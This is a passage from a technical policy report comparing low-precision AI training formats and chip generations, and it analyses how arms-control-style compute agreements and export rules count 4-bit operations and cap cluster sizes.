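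Nvidia compared Ultra's NVFP4 training with BF16 by branching off short BF16 runs of 74 billion tokens at three points. The NVFP4 model's loss was less than 0.4% higher on average. This probably understates the full gap, because each branch started from a model already trained in 4-bit on trillions of tokens. Nvidia never trained Ultra from scratch in BF16, which would have been very expensive. However, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports an earlier from-scratch comparison, in which the gap was just under 1% for a model with 3 billion active parameters and under 0.6% for one with 8 billion. Nvidia has an interest in good results because it sells the chips that run NVFP4, but outsiders can test the released models.

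### Converting the loss gap into computation

Loss falls very slowly as training continues, so closing even a 1% gap can take many more tokens. In one Nvidia experiment, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, the final loss was about 2.5% higher with MXFP4 than with BF16, and about 1.5% higher with NVFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss. If closing each percentage point of the gap takes 36% more tokens, NVFP4 would need almost 60% more to match BF16.

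Wang and colleagues found a smaller penalty on a 20-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Training in MXFP4 took 20% more steps than in BF16 to reach a set loss. The overhead fell to 5% once they stopped weights from switching back and forth between two neighbouring FP4 values, which happens when a weight's master copy is near a rounding boundary. The 5% figure is coarse because the runs covered only about 2 billion tokens and 5% is a single interval between their measurements.

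The most systematic attempt is a formula from Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*. It predicts the loss L of a model with N parameters after training on D tokens:

**L = (A(ρ_N N)^−α + B(ρ_D D)^−β)^γ + ε_f + ε_b + E**

The constants A, B, α, β, γ and E describe ordinary BF16 training, and E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The factors ρ_N and ρ_D account for short formats making the model behave as if it had fewer parameters or had seen fewer tokens. The terms ε_f and ε_b are errors that short formats add in the forward and backward passes, and they stay the same however long training continues.

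For NVFP4, the fitted ρ_N is 0.92, so the model's effective size is 8% smaller, and the two permanent errors add about 0.023 to a loss of around 3. For 8-bit training with block scaling, ρ_N is 0.99 and the permanent errors add about 0.0025. With these values, a model with 0.9 billion parameters trained on 18 billion tokens in BF16 would need 23% more tokens to reach the same loss in NVFP4, but less than 3% more in 8 bits.

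The permanent errors matter more in larger runs, because the rest of the avoidable loss shrinks. For a model the size of Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter model, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the formula implies that extra tokens alone could not close the gap. The developer would also need a larger model, and four to five times the computation. Kim and colleagues conclude that if NVFP4 is three times as fast as BF16 and 8-bit training is 1.8 times as fast, 8-bit training is the better choice for the whole run above about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Every run that the MIRI draft would ban outright is larger than that.

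That conclusion is probably too pessimistic about 4-bit training. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula to models of up to 0.9 billion parameters, and Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run used several thousand times more computation than any of theirs. They also put every main block of the network in NVFP4, while practical recipes exempt the sensitive layers. And Nvidia found that the gap narrowed in larger models. Kim and colleagues are still right that closing the same gap takes more computation when the loss curve is flatter.

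They also found that using NVFP4 only in the backward pass of a 430-million-parameter model raised the loss by as little as 0.32%, compared with at least 0.94% when it was used only in the forward pass. The backward pass accounts for two thirds of the computation. On a B200, combining a 4-bit backward pass with an 8-bit forward pass would give a peak speed three times that of BF16, compared with four times for FP4 throughout.

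Actual speeds are well below these peaks. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (Hu, 2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens on Blackwell-class chips. The work around each multiplication, such as finding scale factors and packing numbers, offset much of the speed gain. The table combines Hu's speeds and loss gaps with Nvidia's rate of 36% more tokens per percentage point of loss, so its last two columns are rough estimates.

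| 4-bit method | Speed relative to BF16 | Final loss above BF16 | Extra tokens to match BF16 | Net speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's software, NVFP4 | 1.47 | 1.34% | 51% | 0.97 |
| The same, last four blocks in BF16 | 1.44 | 0.87% | 31% | 1.10 |
| Hu's software, MXFP4 | 1.98 | 2.11% | 91% | 1.03 |

A developer who added tokens until a 4-bit run matched BF16's loss would gain almost nothing from 4-bit training, but adding tokens is an inefficient way to close the gap. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run, switching the forward pass to BF16 late in training cut the gap by two thirds. If it did the same here, the net speeds of the last two methods would rise to about 1.3 and 1.5.

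A cheating state might accept a 1% gap in loss to keep the whole speedup, since Nvidia's 4-bit models did about as well on tests as their higher-precision counterparts. A verifier should therefore treat the raw speedup as the upper limit on the time 4-bit training can save. That speedup is currently about a factor of two over BF16, and better software could raise it towards three on a B200.

Time estimates for Hu's fastest methods also need a different utilisation figure. The MXFP4 method did useful work at 86% of the chip's BF16 peak, which is only 22% of the FP4 peak if FP4 is four times as fast as BF16, and 14% if it is six times as fast. Assuming the usual 50% of the FP4 peak would therefore give an estimate less than half as long as a covert run would need with this software.

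### Which chips gain

A chip runs a format natively if its matrix units can multiply numbers in that format directly. The table gives peak speeds in TFLOP/s. Rubin's FP8 and FP4 speeds are 3.5 times those of the B200's rack version.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 | Fastest format relative to an A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | not native | not native | 1 |
| H100 | 989 | 1,978 | not native | 6 |
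| B200 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 29 |
| B300 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 43 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 112 |

An older chip can still simulate a shorter format. The software rounds each number to an FP4 value, converts it back to 16 bits and multiplies as usual. Wang and colleagues did this on AMD's MI300X, and according to *NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter run used the same method. The resulting model has all the rounding errors of FP4, but the chip works no faster. A state with only A100s would therefore gain no speed by training in 4 or 8 bits.

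8-bit and 4-bit formats widen the speed gap between old and new chips. A Rubin is 13 times as fast as an A100 when both use BF16, and 112 times as fast when each uses its fastest format. Much of that increase doesn't depend on 4-bit training, whose quality is still unsettled, since a Rubin in FP8 is 56 times as fast as an A100 in BF16. Compared with an H100, a Rubin is four times as fast when both use BF16 and almost nine times as fast when both use FP8.

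New software can also speed up training on chips a state already has. B200s first shipped in 2024, but Nvidia did not publish its 4-bit recipe until September 2025, and Hu's faster software followed a year later. The recipes and code are public, so a state with hidden B200s could have shortened its training runs over that period without obtaining more chips.

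## Chips and days needed for a fixed amount of training

The speedups from faster hardware and shorter number formats multiply. This section illustrates their combined effect with a fixed training run of 10^25 FLOP, which is the ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention and ten times the MIRI draft's limit. The requirements scale in proportion to the FLOP, so a run of 10^24 FLOP needs a tenth of the chips or a tenth of the days.

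### A run of 10^25 FLOP on paper

At 40% utilisation, Clark's figure after allowing for failures, an A100 performs 312 × 10^12 × 0.4, or about 1.25 × 10^14, useful operations per second. In 90 days (7.776 million seconds), it performs 9.70 × 10^20, so a training run of 10^25 operations needs about 10,300 A100s. If the state has only 1,000 A100s, they perform 1.08 × 10^22 operations a day and need 927 days.

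The same calculation for the later chips, with the B200 and B300 in their eight-chip server versions, gives:

| Chip and format | Peak speed (TFLOP/s) | Chips for a 90-day run | Days with 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 312 | 10,300 | 927 |
| H100, BF16 | 989 | 3,250 | 293 |
| H100, FP8 | 1,978 | 1,625 | 146 |
| B200, FP8 | 4,500 | 714 | 64 |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 357 | 32 |
| B300, FP4 | 13,500 | 238 | 21 |
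| Rubin, BF16 | 4,000 | 804 | 72 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 17,500 | 184 | 17 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 35,000 | 92 | 8 |

On these numbers, a training run that would take 1,000 A100s two and a half years would take 1,000 Rubins about a week. A state that could wait 90 days would need only 92 Rubins, or about one and a third of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, provided the model fits in their memory.

### How much comes from the hardware and how much from the format

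A Rubin in NVFP4 has 112 times the peak speed of an A100 in BF16. Going through Rubin's own BF16 speed splits that factor in two:

**35,000 / 312 = (4,000 / 312) × (35,000 / 4,000) = 12.8 × 8.75**

Better hardware at 16 bits contributes a factor of 12.8, and the number format contributes a factor of 8.75. On a Rubin, moving from BF16 to FP8 multiplies the speed by 4.4, and moving from FP8 to NVFP4 doubles it again. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplied factors into sums, hardware contributes 54% of the gain and format 46%.

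The split between hardware and precision is a little artificial, because the 8.75-fold gain from shorter formats also depends on chips built to run them faster. However, a developer can get the 16-bit gain more reliably, because any ordinary training program can use it, while the remaining gain requires a training method that works in 8 or 4 bits.

The total speedup is much smaller when measured from an H100. A Rubin in NVFP4 has 17.7 times the peak speed of an H100 in FP8. A factor of 8.8 comes from the faster chip at equal precision, and a factor of two comes from using 4 bits instead of 8.

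### Timed runs of a large model

All the figures so far are based on peak speeds and an assumed utilisation. *MLPerf Training*, a set of tests from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how long a complete system, including memory, networks and software, takes to train a model to a target quality. If coarse rounding slows learning, the system takes longer to reach the target, so the results include some of the quality penalty of 4-bit training.

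Until mid-2026 the most demanding language test used Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, meaning that it uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* lists the test conditions, which include a public dataset of web text and sequences of 8,192 tokens.

Nvidia entered 512-chip systems in two rounds, version 5.0 in June 2025 and version 5.1 that November. The B200s and B300s were in 72-chip racks, which Nvidia sells as the GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72. Nvidia reports the times in the first two rows below, and its *3 Ways NVFP4 Accelerates AI Training and Inference* gives the time in the last row. The 84 minutes follows from Nvidia's reported speed ratio of 3.2.

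| 512 chips | Round | Minutes | Measured speed relative to H100 | Datasheet speed relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 5.0 | 269.1 | 1 | 1 |
| B200 rack, FP8 | 5.0 | 121.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| B200 rack, NVFP4 | 5.1 | about 84 | 3.2 | 5.1 |
| B300 rack, NVFP4 | 5.1 | 64.6 | 4.2 | 7.6 |

Most of the shortfall comes from the 4-bit format. In FP8, the B200 delivered 88% of the advantage over the H100 that its datasheet implies. Switching the same chips to NVFP4 should have doubled their speed, but speed rose only 1.4-fold, and part of that gain came from other software improvements between the two rounds. In the last row, the measured advantage is 55% of what the datasheet implies.

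Larger clusters gave similar ratios. NVIDIA trained the model on 2,560 B200s with NVFP4 in 18.79 minutes, three times as fast as an earlier entry with the same number of Hopper chips, the H100's generation. With 5,120 B200s, the time fell to 10 minutes. NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* reports that Microsoft finished in 7.07 minutes with 8,192 B200s in version 6.0, in June 2026. Going from 512 chips to 8,192 raised total chip time by roughly a third, so the losses from scale were modest on these networks. A stock of 10,300 A100s would probably lose more chip time to scale than a stock of a few hundred newer chips.

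Training speed can also increase by more than the datasheet's peak figures. In the June 2026 round, B300 racks trained up to 1.6 times as fast as B200 racks, although the B300's 4-bit peak is only 1.5 times as high and its 8-bit peak is the same. NVIDIA attributes the difference to larger memory, which lets developers split a model among fewer chips, and to a higher power limit.

### From peak speed to measured speed

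Ratios between chips don't show how far each one falls short of its own peak. NVIDIA's *Performance*, a page of test results for the company's training software, fills that gap by listing the useful operations per second that each chip achieves. For Llama 3.1 405B, on 1,024 H100s and on 256 of each later chip, the figures are:

| Chip and format | Measured speed (TFLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|
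| H100, FP8 | 822 | 42% |
| B200 rack, FP8 | 2,129 | 43% |
| B200 rack, NVFP4 | 2,944 | 29% |
| B300 rack, FP8 | 2,646 | 53% |
| B300 rack, NVFP4 | 3,575 | 24% |

The usual assumption of 40% is therefore about right for 8-bit training of a large dense model on an H100 or B200, and low for a B300. It is too high for 4-bit training. A speed estimated as 40% of the 4-bit peak needs to be reduced to about 74% of that estimate for a B200 rack and 60% for a B300 rack.

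These speeds agree well with the MLPerf times. A B300 in NVFP4 performs 4.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 in FP8, and it reached the quality target 4.2 times as fast. 4-bit rounding evidently required little extra training in a run this short, but this result doesn't establish how much it would require over trillions of tokens.

### Rubin's first results

Rubin first appeared in MLPerf Training in version 6.1, published on 16 November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubins trained DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, in 4.14 minutes, while 1,024 B300s took 8.03 minutes. Rubin's lead was smaller on the other six tests. It was 1.6 times as fast at pretraining gpt-oss-20B and Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.4 to 1.5 times as fast on the tests for an image generator, a recommendation system and two kinds of post-training.

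On paper, a Rubin is 2.3 times as fast as a rack-version B300 in NVFP4 and 3.5 times as fast in 8 bits, but the best measured gain is 2 times. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (January 2026) came close, predicting a gain of 1.5 to 2 times for most workloads without special tuning. NVIDIA projects that Rubin can train a model with ten trillion parameters using a quarter as many chips as the B200, but the measured gains, up to 1.6 times from the B200 to the B300 and up to 2 times from the B300 to Rubin, multiply to at most 3.2.

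At this size, adding chips shortened training almost proportionally. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that going from 256 Rubin chips to 1,024 cut the time for the DeepSeek-V3 training benchmark from 16 minutes to about four, a scaling efficiency of 97%.

The version 6.1 suite no longer includes Llama 3.1 405B, so Rubin's speed on a large dense model has to be estimated. If a Rubin is 1.6 to 2 times as fast as a B300, the range in the three pretraining tests, it would sustain about 5,700 to 7,200 TFLOP/s. That is 16% to 20% of its 4-bit peak, so a speed estimate that assumes 40% of peak has to be multiplied by 0.4 to 0.5.

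In practice, Rubin is then 46 to 57 times as fast as an A100 at 40% utilisation, about half the 112-fold advantage on paper. If Rubin keeps its full 12.8-fold lead at 16 bits, the low-precision format contributes a further factor of about 4, compared with 8.75 on the datasheet.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Most of the newer tests use mixture-of-experts models, on which every chip's utilisation is much lower. An earlier edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* lists 256 H100s training Qwen3 235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 238 TFLOP/s each in 8-bit arithmetic, or 12% of peak. At that speed, a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days would need 5,400 H100s, more than three times the paper figure.

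B300s in racks reached 974 TFLOP/s on the same model, 4.1 times the H100's speed, although their datasheet peak for 8-bit arithmetic is only 2.5 times the H100's. The racks' faster links between chips are the most likely reason for the larger gap, because chips exchange a lot of data when training these models.

Nvidia's tests of the B300 in both kinds of system support that explanation. B300s in racks were 11% faster than B300s in ordinary servers on a small model that needs only eight chips, and 79% faster on DeepSeek-V3, which was spread over 256 chips. An inventory that lists only the type of chip would not show that difference.

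Shorter formats, however, helped much less than on a dense model. Moving DeepSeek-V3 from BF16 to 8 bits raised the measured speed by 28% on B200 racks and 13% on B300 racks, compared with the 100% gain on the datasheet. A later edition of NVIDIA's *Performance* lists Nemotron 3 Super, one of the models Nvidia pretrained in 4 bits, as only 2% to 4% faster in NVFP4 than in 8 bits. These models spend much of their time on work other than large matrix multiplications.

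A state training a mixture-of-experts model would therefore gain mostly from newer racks and little from 4-bit arithmetic with 2026 software.

### What MLPerf leaves out

At the speed NVIDIA reports, up to 1,960 TFLOP/s per chip, 512 B200s perform about 7 × 10^21 operations in a 121-minute MLPerf run. That is less than a thousandth of 10^25 FLOP and below the level at which the MIRI draft would start monitoring. Over such a short time few chips fail, and engineers don't have to fix a training run that has diverged. Production runs last weeks or months, and each interruption sends the run back to its last saved state. Clark's factor of 1.5 for bugs and failures is a reasonable, if rough, allowance for the lost time.

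The entries are also unusually well tuned. For the June 2026 round, Nvidia rewrote much of the software around the matrix units. Two of the changes together sped up training by more than 8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 93% for gpt-oss-20B. In its first 4-bit entries, Nvidia switched to FP8 for the last few training steps to recover accuracy. A small secret team might not match this work from scratch, but it could use most of the improvements because Nvidia releases them in its public software.

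Vendors and their customers submit the MLPerf results and choose which systems to enter. MLCommons sets the rules and other participants review the entries, which makes outright exaggeration difficult. However, the *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026) prints the submitters' commentary with a notice that it does not reflect MLCommons' views. Nvidia also chooses which entries to compare in its headline ratios, and speed per chip is not an official MLPerf measure.

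The company's separate speed tables have a further bias. For mixture-of-experts models, the testers forced tokens to be spread evenly among the experts. In a real run, some experts receive more work than others, and the chips that hold the less busy experts have to wait.

All these omissions make a real run slower than the benchmark suggests, while software improvements make it faster. DeepSeek-V3 training on B300 racks became 1.3 times as fast between two releases three months apart, with no change to the chips. Rubin's software is the newest of any chip in these comparisons, and NVIDIA already reports shorter times on three of the tests, though MLCommons has not verified those reruns.

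### The corrected number of chips

The next table recalculates the number of chips needed for the 90-day run of a dense model. The fourth column uses the measured speeds and, for Rubin, the estimate above. The last column adds Clark's 50% allowance for failures, which the 40% figure already includes. The B200 and B300 rows use the slightly faster rack versions.

| Chip and format | At 40% of peak | At 20% of peak | At measured speed | Measured, with failures |
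|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100, BF16 | 10,300 | 20,600 | no result | no result |
| H100, FP8 | 1,625 | 3,250 | 1,560 | 2,350 |
| B200 rack, FP8 | 643 | 1,290 | 604 | 906 |
| B200 rack, NVFP4 | 322 | 643 | 437 | 655 |
| B300 rack, NVFP4 | 214 | 429 | 360 | 540 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 92 | 184 | 180–225 | 270–340 |

Halving utilisation from 40% to 20% doubles every entry but does not change the ratios between chips. Using measured speeds does change the ratios, because it hardly affects the number of H100s needed and more than doubles the number of Rubins. At these speeds, the run takes 141 days on 1,000 H100s and 16 to 20 days on 1,000 Rubins. Allowing for failures raises these times to 211 days and 24 to 30 days. The on-paper figure of eight days for 1,000 Rubins is therefore too short by a factor of two to four.

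At any reasonable utilisation, the state would need far fewer of the newest chips than of the oldest. Even if A100s ran at 60% of their peak, which is Clark's figure before he allows for failures, and Rubins ran at only 16%, it would need 6,900 A100s or 225 Rubins, a 30-fold difference. A few hundred Rubins can do in three months what would take a large data centre full of A100s. This holds without 4-bit training too, since 184 Rubins would be enough in FP8 at 40% utilisation.

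The comparison with the H100 is less certain. One Rubin replaces almost 18 H100s at datasheet speeds, but only seven to nine at measured speeds for a dense model. A verifier who used the datasheet ratio would overestimate the computing power of a hidden stock of Rubins, relative to a stock of H100s, by a factor of two or more.

On the B200 and B300, 4-bit arithmetic cut the training time for a large dense model by about a quarter compared with FP8, and for Nemotron 3 Super by almost nothing, so the evidence doesn't support assuming that it will halve a run. Better software could increase the savings. If Rubin reached 24% of its peak 4-bit speed, as the B300 did, the 90-day run would need about 154 chips before any allowance for failures.

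## How agreements count low-precision operations

Training a given model on given data takes roughly the same number of multiplications in any number format. An agreement with a FLOP limit has to specify whether multiplying two 4-bit numbers counts as a whole operation or a fraction of one, and this choice can determine whether a run near the limit is legal. Limits on cluster size raise a similar problem. The MIRI draft sets its limit in H100-equivalents, and a Rubin chip can count as four H100s or nine, depending on the format used for the comparison.

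### Total processing performance by chip and format

TPP comes from US export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) defines it as:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-adds per second, and the bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied. The factor of two is there because datasheets count a multiply-add as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the peak speed in TFLOP/s.

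The bureau excludes speeds that depend on sparsity, such as the highest 4-bit speed NVIDIA lists for Rubin, 50,000 TFLOP/s for running finished models. Rubin's dense 4-bit speed for training is 35,000 TFLOP/s.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | H100-equivalents by 16-bit speed | H100-equivalents by highest TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,824 | not native | 1 | 1 |
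| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 4.0 | 8.8 |

On the H100 and B200, speed doubles each time the bit length halves, so TPP is the same in every format. On the B300 and Rubin, TPP is higher in the shortest formats. A Rubin is therefore about four H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed and about nine by its 4-bit training speed.

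Analysts who count chips face the same choice. Epoch AI converts most chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their dense 8-bit speed by the H100's. For Rubin, this gives the same result as using the highest TPP, but it rates the B300 at 2.3 H100-equivalents instead of 3.4 because it leaves out the chip's extra 4-bit speed. Two estimates of the same stock of B300s could therefore differ by about 50% even if both use the same chip count.

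### The MIRI draft's two rules

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues counts the FLOP in a training run either as FP16-equivalent operations or as total operations in the format used, whichever is higher. It does not define the equivalence. The natural reading is to scale by bits, so that a 4-bit operation equals a quarter of a 16-bit one and a 32-bit operation equals two. Under that reading, each operation in a 4-bit run counts as one FLOP because the plain total is higher, and each operation in a 32-bit run counts as two because the FP16-equivalent is higher.

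The plain total prevents developers from lowering their count by using short numbers. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, mostly in NVFP4. If each 4-bit operation counted as a quarter, that run would fall below the draft's 10^24 limit as long as less than a third of its operations used 16 bits. The FP16-equivalent prevents developers from lowering their count by packing more work into fewer, longer operations, though this is less of a concern because longer formats are slower on all these chips.

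The draft's hardware cap of 16 H100-equivalents is meant to make a prohibited run on unmonitored chips impractically slow, however fast each chip is. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in FP16, or a TPP of 15,824.

The two definitions allow the same number of H100s but different numbers of Rubins. The cap allows 3.96 Rubins by 16-bit speed (15,824 / 4,000) but only 1.81 by highest TPP (253,184 / 140,000). The draft defines a cluster's capacity as the sum of its chips' TPP but does not specify which format's TPP to use. The US rule uses the highest.

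### The time to 10^24 FLOP on an unmonitored cluster

A banned training run of 10^24 FLOP takes two years on 16 H100s in FP8 at 50% utilisation. Rubins would finish sooner under either reading of the cap. If the parties count by highest TPP, the total of 253,184 allows a Rubin cluster with a 4-bit peak of about 63,300 TFLOP/s (253,184 divided by four bits). At 50% utilisation, that cluster performs 2.73 × 10^21 operations a day and finishes in 366 days. If they count by 16-bit speed, the cap allows 3.96 Rubins, which have a 4-bit peak of about 138,500 TFLOP/s and finish in 167 days at the same utilisation.

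| Chip and format | Days, counted by highest TPP | Days, counted by 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 731 | 731 |
| B200, FP4 | 366 | 366 |
| B300, FP4 | 366 | 244 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 731 | 334 |
| Rubin, NVFP4 | 366 | 167 |

A TPP cap limits the bits a cluster can process per second. Training time therefore depends on the length of the numbers and hardly at all on the chip's generation. The run takes two years at 8 bits and one year at 4. A cap on 16-bit speed gets weaker whenever a new chip speeds up short formats more than long ones, as the B300 and Rubin did.

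Reaching the draft's lower limit for post-training, 10^23 FLOP, takes a tenth as long. Sixteen H100s would need 73 days. Rubins in NVFP4 would need 37 days under the TPP reading and 17 under the 16-bit reading.

The table uses fractions of a chip, which makes the newest hardware look slightly better than it is. Only one whole Rubin fits under the TPP cap, and it would need 661 days. Three fit under the 16-bit cap, because a fourth would exceed it by about 1%, and those three would need 220 days. The draft's separate limit on a cluster's memory does not rule out three Rubins. Seven B200s almost exactly fill the cap under either reading, so a one-year run does not depend on access to Rubin.

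Utilisation makes a bigger difference, because the published speeds for 4-bit training are well below 50% of peak. At the speeds Nvidia measured on a large dense model, 16 H100s would take about 880 days. Rubin chips running at an estimated 5,700 to 7,200 TFLOP/s would take 890 to 1,120 days under the TPP cap and 410 to 510 days under the 16-bit cap. With 2026 software, counting by TPP therefore preserves the two-year margin, while counting by 16-bit speed roughly halves it. Better 4-bit software would move both ranges towards the figures in the table.

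Scher and colleagues accept that the cap may have to come down, perhaps to eight H100-equivalents. Under the TPP reading, that would, on paper, bring a 4-bit run back to two years. The head of the agreement's technical body could make such a change immediately if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council, initially the US and China, approved it.

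### Export controls, EU guidelines and limits without a format

The 2023 US rule requires a licence to export data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more to China and some other countries. A chip reaches that threshold at 300 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit format or 600 trillion in an 8-bit format. The A100 is just above it, with a TPP of 4,992. Using a chip's highest TPP across formats makes sense for an export control because the seller cannot know which format the buyer will use.

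In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. A B200 exceeds the TPP limit in any format. According to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, applicants must also add up the TPP of all the chips in a shipment, so exporters already do the sum that the MIRI draft would require for a cluster.

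Formulas of this kind can go out of date. An earlier US measure of computer performance also accounted for operations on short numbers. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that officials replaced it because it had come to give machines built from cheap, widely available processors ratings similar to those of specialised supercomputers.

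The EU measures the size of a training run and does not rate chips. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on the AI Act, tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision. A 4-bit run therefore reaches the Act's 10^25 FLOP threshold after the same number of operations as a 16-bit run.

Developers may estimate their total operations in either of two ways, within a margin of 30%. The first method counts six operations per parameter per token and gives the same answer in any number format. The second multiplies chip-hours by peak speed and utilisation, so the answer depends on the format. In one of the Commission's examples, a model took 370,000 H100-hours. At the 16-bit peak speed of 989 TFLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the developer had trained in FP8 at the same utilisation, the total would be twice as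 high. On Rubin, mistaking a 4-bit run for a 16-bit one would make the estimate almost nine times too low, unless the utilisation figure were also corrected. An inspector who reconstructs a run from chip-hours therefore also needs evidence of the format.

Two of the proposals compared by Koopmanschap and Barten limit clusters by FLOP/s, but the comparison does not specify a number format for either limit. Aguirre would require oversight from 10^18 FLOP/s. NVIDIA rates a rack of 72 Rubin chips at 0.29 × 10^18 FLOP/s in BF16, 1.26 × 10^18 in FP8 and 2.52 × 10^18 in NVFP4, so the rack is below that threshold in BF16 but above it in the other two formats. *A Narrow Path* would require a licence from 10^17 FLOP/s, a threshold that takes 25 Rubin chips to reach in BF16 but only three in NVFP4.

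### What a 4-bit operation should count as

The simplest rule is to count every operation as one, whatever its precision. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends this in *Measuring Training Compute*, arguing that the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities. Nvidia's long comparison of 4-bit and 8-bit training supports that view, since the two models took the same number of operations and scored about the same on most tests. Equal counting is also easy to check, because it requires only the size of the model and the amount of data.

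The rule somewhat overstates what 4-bit training achieves. Most experiments found a slightly higher loss in 4 bits for the same number of operations, and the gap would presumably be wider in any future 2-bit format. This error is tolerable for a safety limit because it can only make the rule slightly too strict.

Weighting by bits tracks the cost of the hardware more closely, so TPP is a reasonable way to rate a chip before anyone knows how its owner will use it. But it is a poor way to measure a training run, because an 8-bit operation would count for half as much as a 16-bit one while contributing nearly as much to training. A limit of 10^24 operations would in effect become 2 × 10^24 in 8 bits and 4 × 10^24 in 4 bits.

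In principle, the most accurate method is to weight each operation by the measured number of BF16 operations it replaces in training, but nobody has a stable figure for this. The formula from Kim and colleagues makes a 4-bit operation worth about 0.8 of a 16-bit one for a small model, but only 0.20 to 0.25 for a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens. Test scores suggest a weight close to one. The right figure also rises whenever somebody finds a better training recipe, and a state with a secret recipe would have no reason to disclose it. Keeping the weights up to date would take repeated large training runs, which the agreement exists to restrict.

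Equal counting is therefore the best of the three methods for measuring the size of a run, and the MIRI draft already uses it for short formats. The draft's weakness is that it measures its cluster cap in different units, TPP. A 4-bit operation counts fully towards the FLOP limit but uses up only half as much of the TPP cap as an 8-bit operation. The parties could fix this by capping a cluster's dense operations per second in the fastest format its chips support. If the cap were set at the 31,648 TFLOP/s that sixteen H100s reach on that measure, any cluster at the cap would need two years for 10^24 FLOP at 50% utilisation, whatever its format.

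A single Rubin, at 35,000 TFLOP/s, would exceed such a cap, although it matches only seven to nine H100s in measured training speed. So inspectors would have to account for every Rubin individually.

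## Memory per chip and the smallest workable cluster

The number of chips a training run needs depends on their memory as well as their speed. The model and all its working data during training must fit in the chips' memory, mostly in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast memory beside each processor. From the A100 to Rubin, memory per chip rose 3.6-fold while 16-bit speed rose 12.8-fold. A few new chips can therefore be fast enough for a run but have too little memory to hold the model.

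### What training keeps in memory

A model takes up far more memory during training than afterwards. *ZeRO* (2019), which introduced a widely used memory-saving method, gives the standard count of the memory needed to train with Adam, the most common algorithm for updating parameters. For each parameter, Adam stores a running average of recent gradients (momentum) and another of their squares (variance).

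| Item | Format | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used in the calculations | 16-bit | 2 |
| Gradients | 16-bit | 2 |
| Master copy of the weights | 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's momentum | 32-bit | 4 |
| Adam's variance | 32-bit | 4 |
| Total | | 16 |

The weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, fill only 3 GB. Its training state takes 24 GB, and *ZeRO* notes that a chip with 32 GB of memory could not train the model with the standard software of the time.

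Most of the remaining memory holds activations, the intermediate results that each layer produces in the forward pass and the software keeps for the backward pass. Activations grow with the amount of text being processed as well as with the model, so they don't take up a fixed number of bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives a breakdown for Llama 3.1 405B: 810 GB of weights, 1,620 GB of gradients, 4,860 GB of optimiser state (including the master copy) and 5,575 GB of activations. The total of 12,865 GB would fill 161 H100s. NVIDIA counts gradients at 32 bits, so the weights, gradients and optimiser state take 18 bytes per parameter instead of 16.

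Switching to 4-bit arithmetic can shorten a run a good deal, but it hardly changes the memory the run needs. The matrix units work on 8-bit or 4-bit copies, while the master weights and Adam's averages normally stay at 32 bits. If weights and gradients take one byte each, the total falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 14. Storing the weights in NVFP4 saves about 1.4 bytes. FP8 also shrinks some activations, but NVIDIA puts the saving for DeepSeek-V3 at only about 12%. Storing both of Adam's averages in 16 bits would save more, cutting the total from 16 bytes to 12.

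### A model with a trillion parameters

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters has 16 TB of training state. Microsoft AI (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model of this size, MAI-Thinking-1, which uses 35 billion of its parameters for each token. The table shows how many chips it takes to hold the training state, excluding activations. The B200 and B300 memory capacities come from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Vera Rubin NVL576 AI server* (2025).

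| Chip | HBM per chip (GB) | Chips to hold 16 TB |
|---|---|---|
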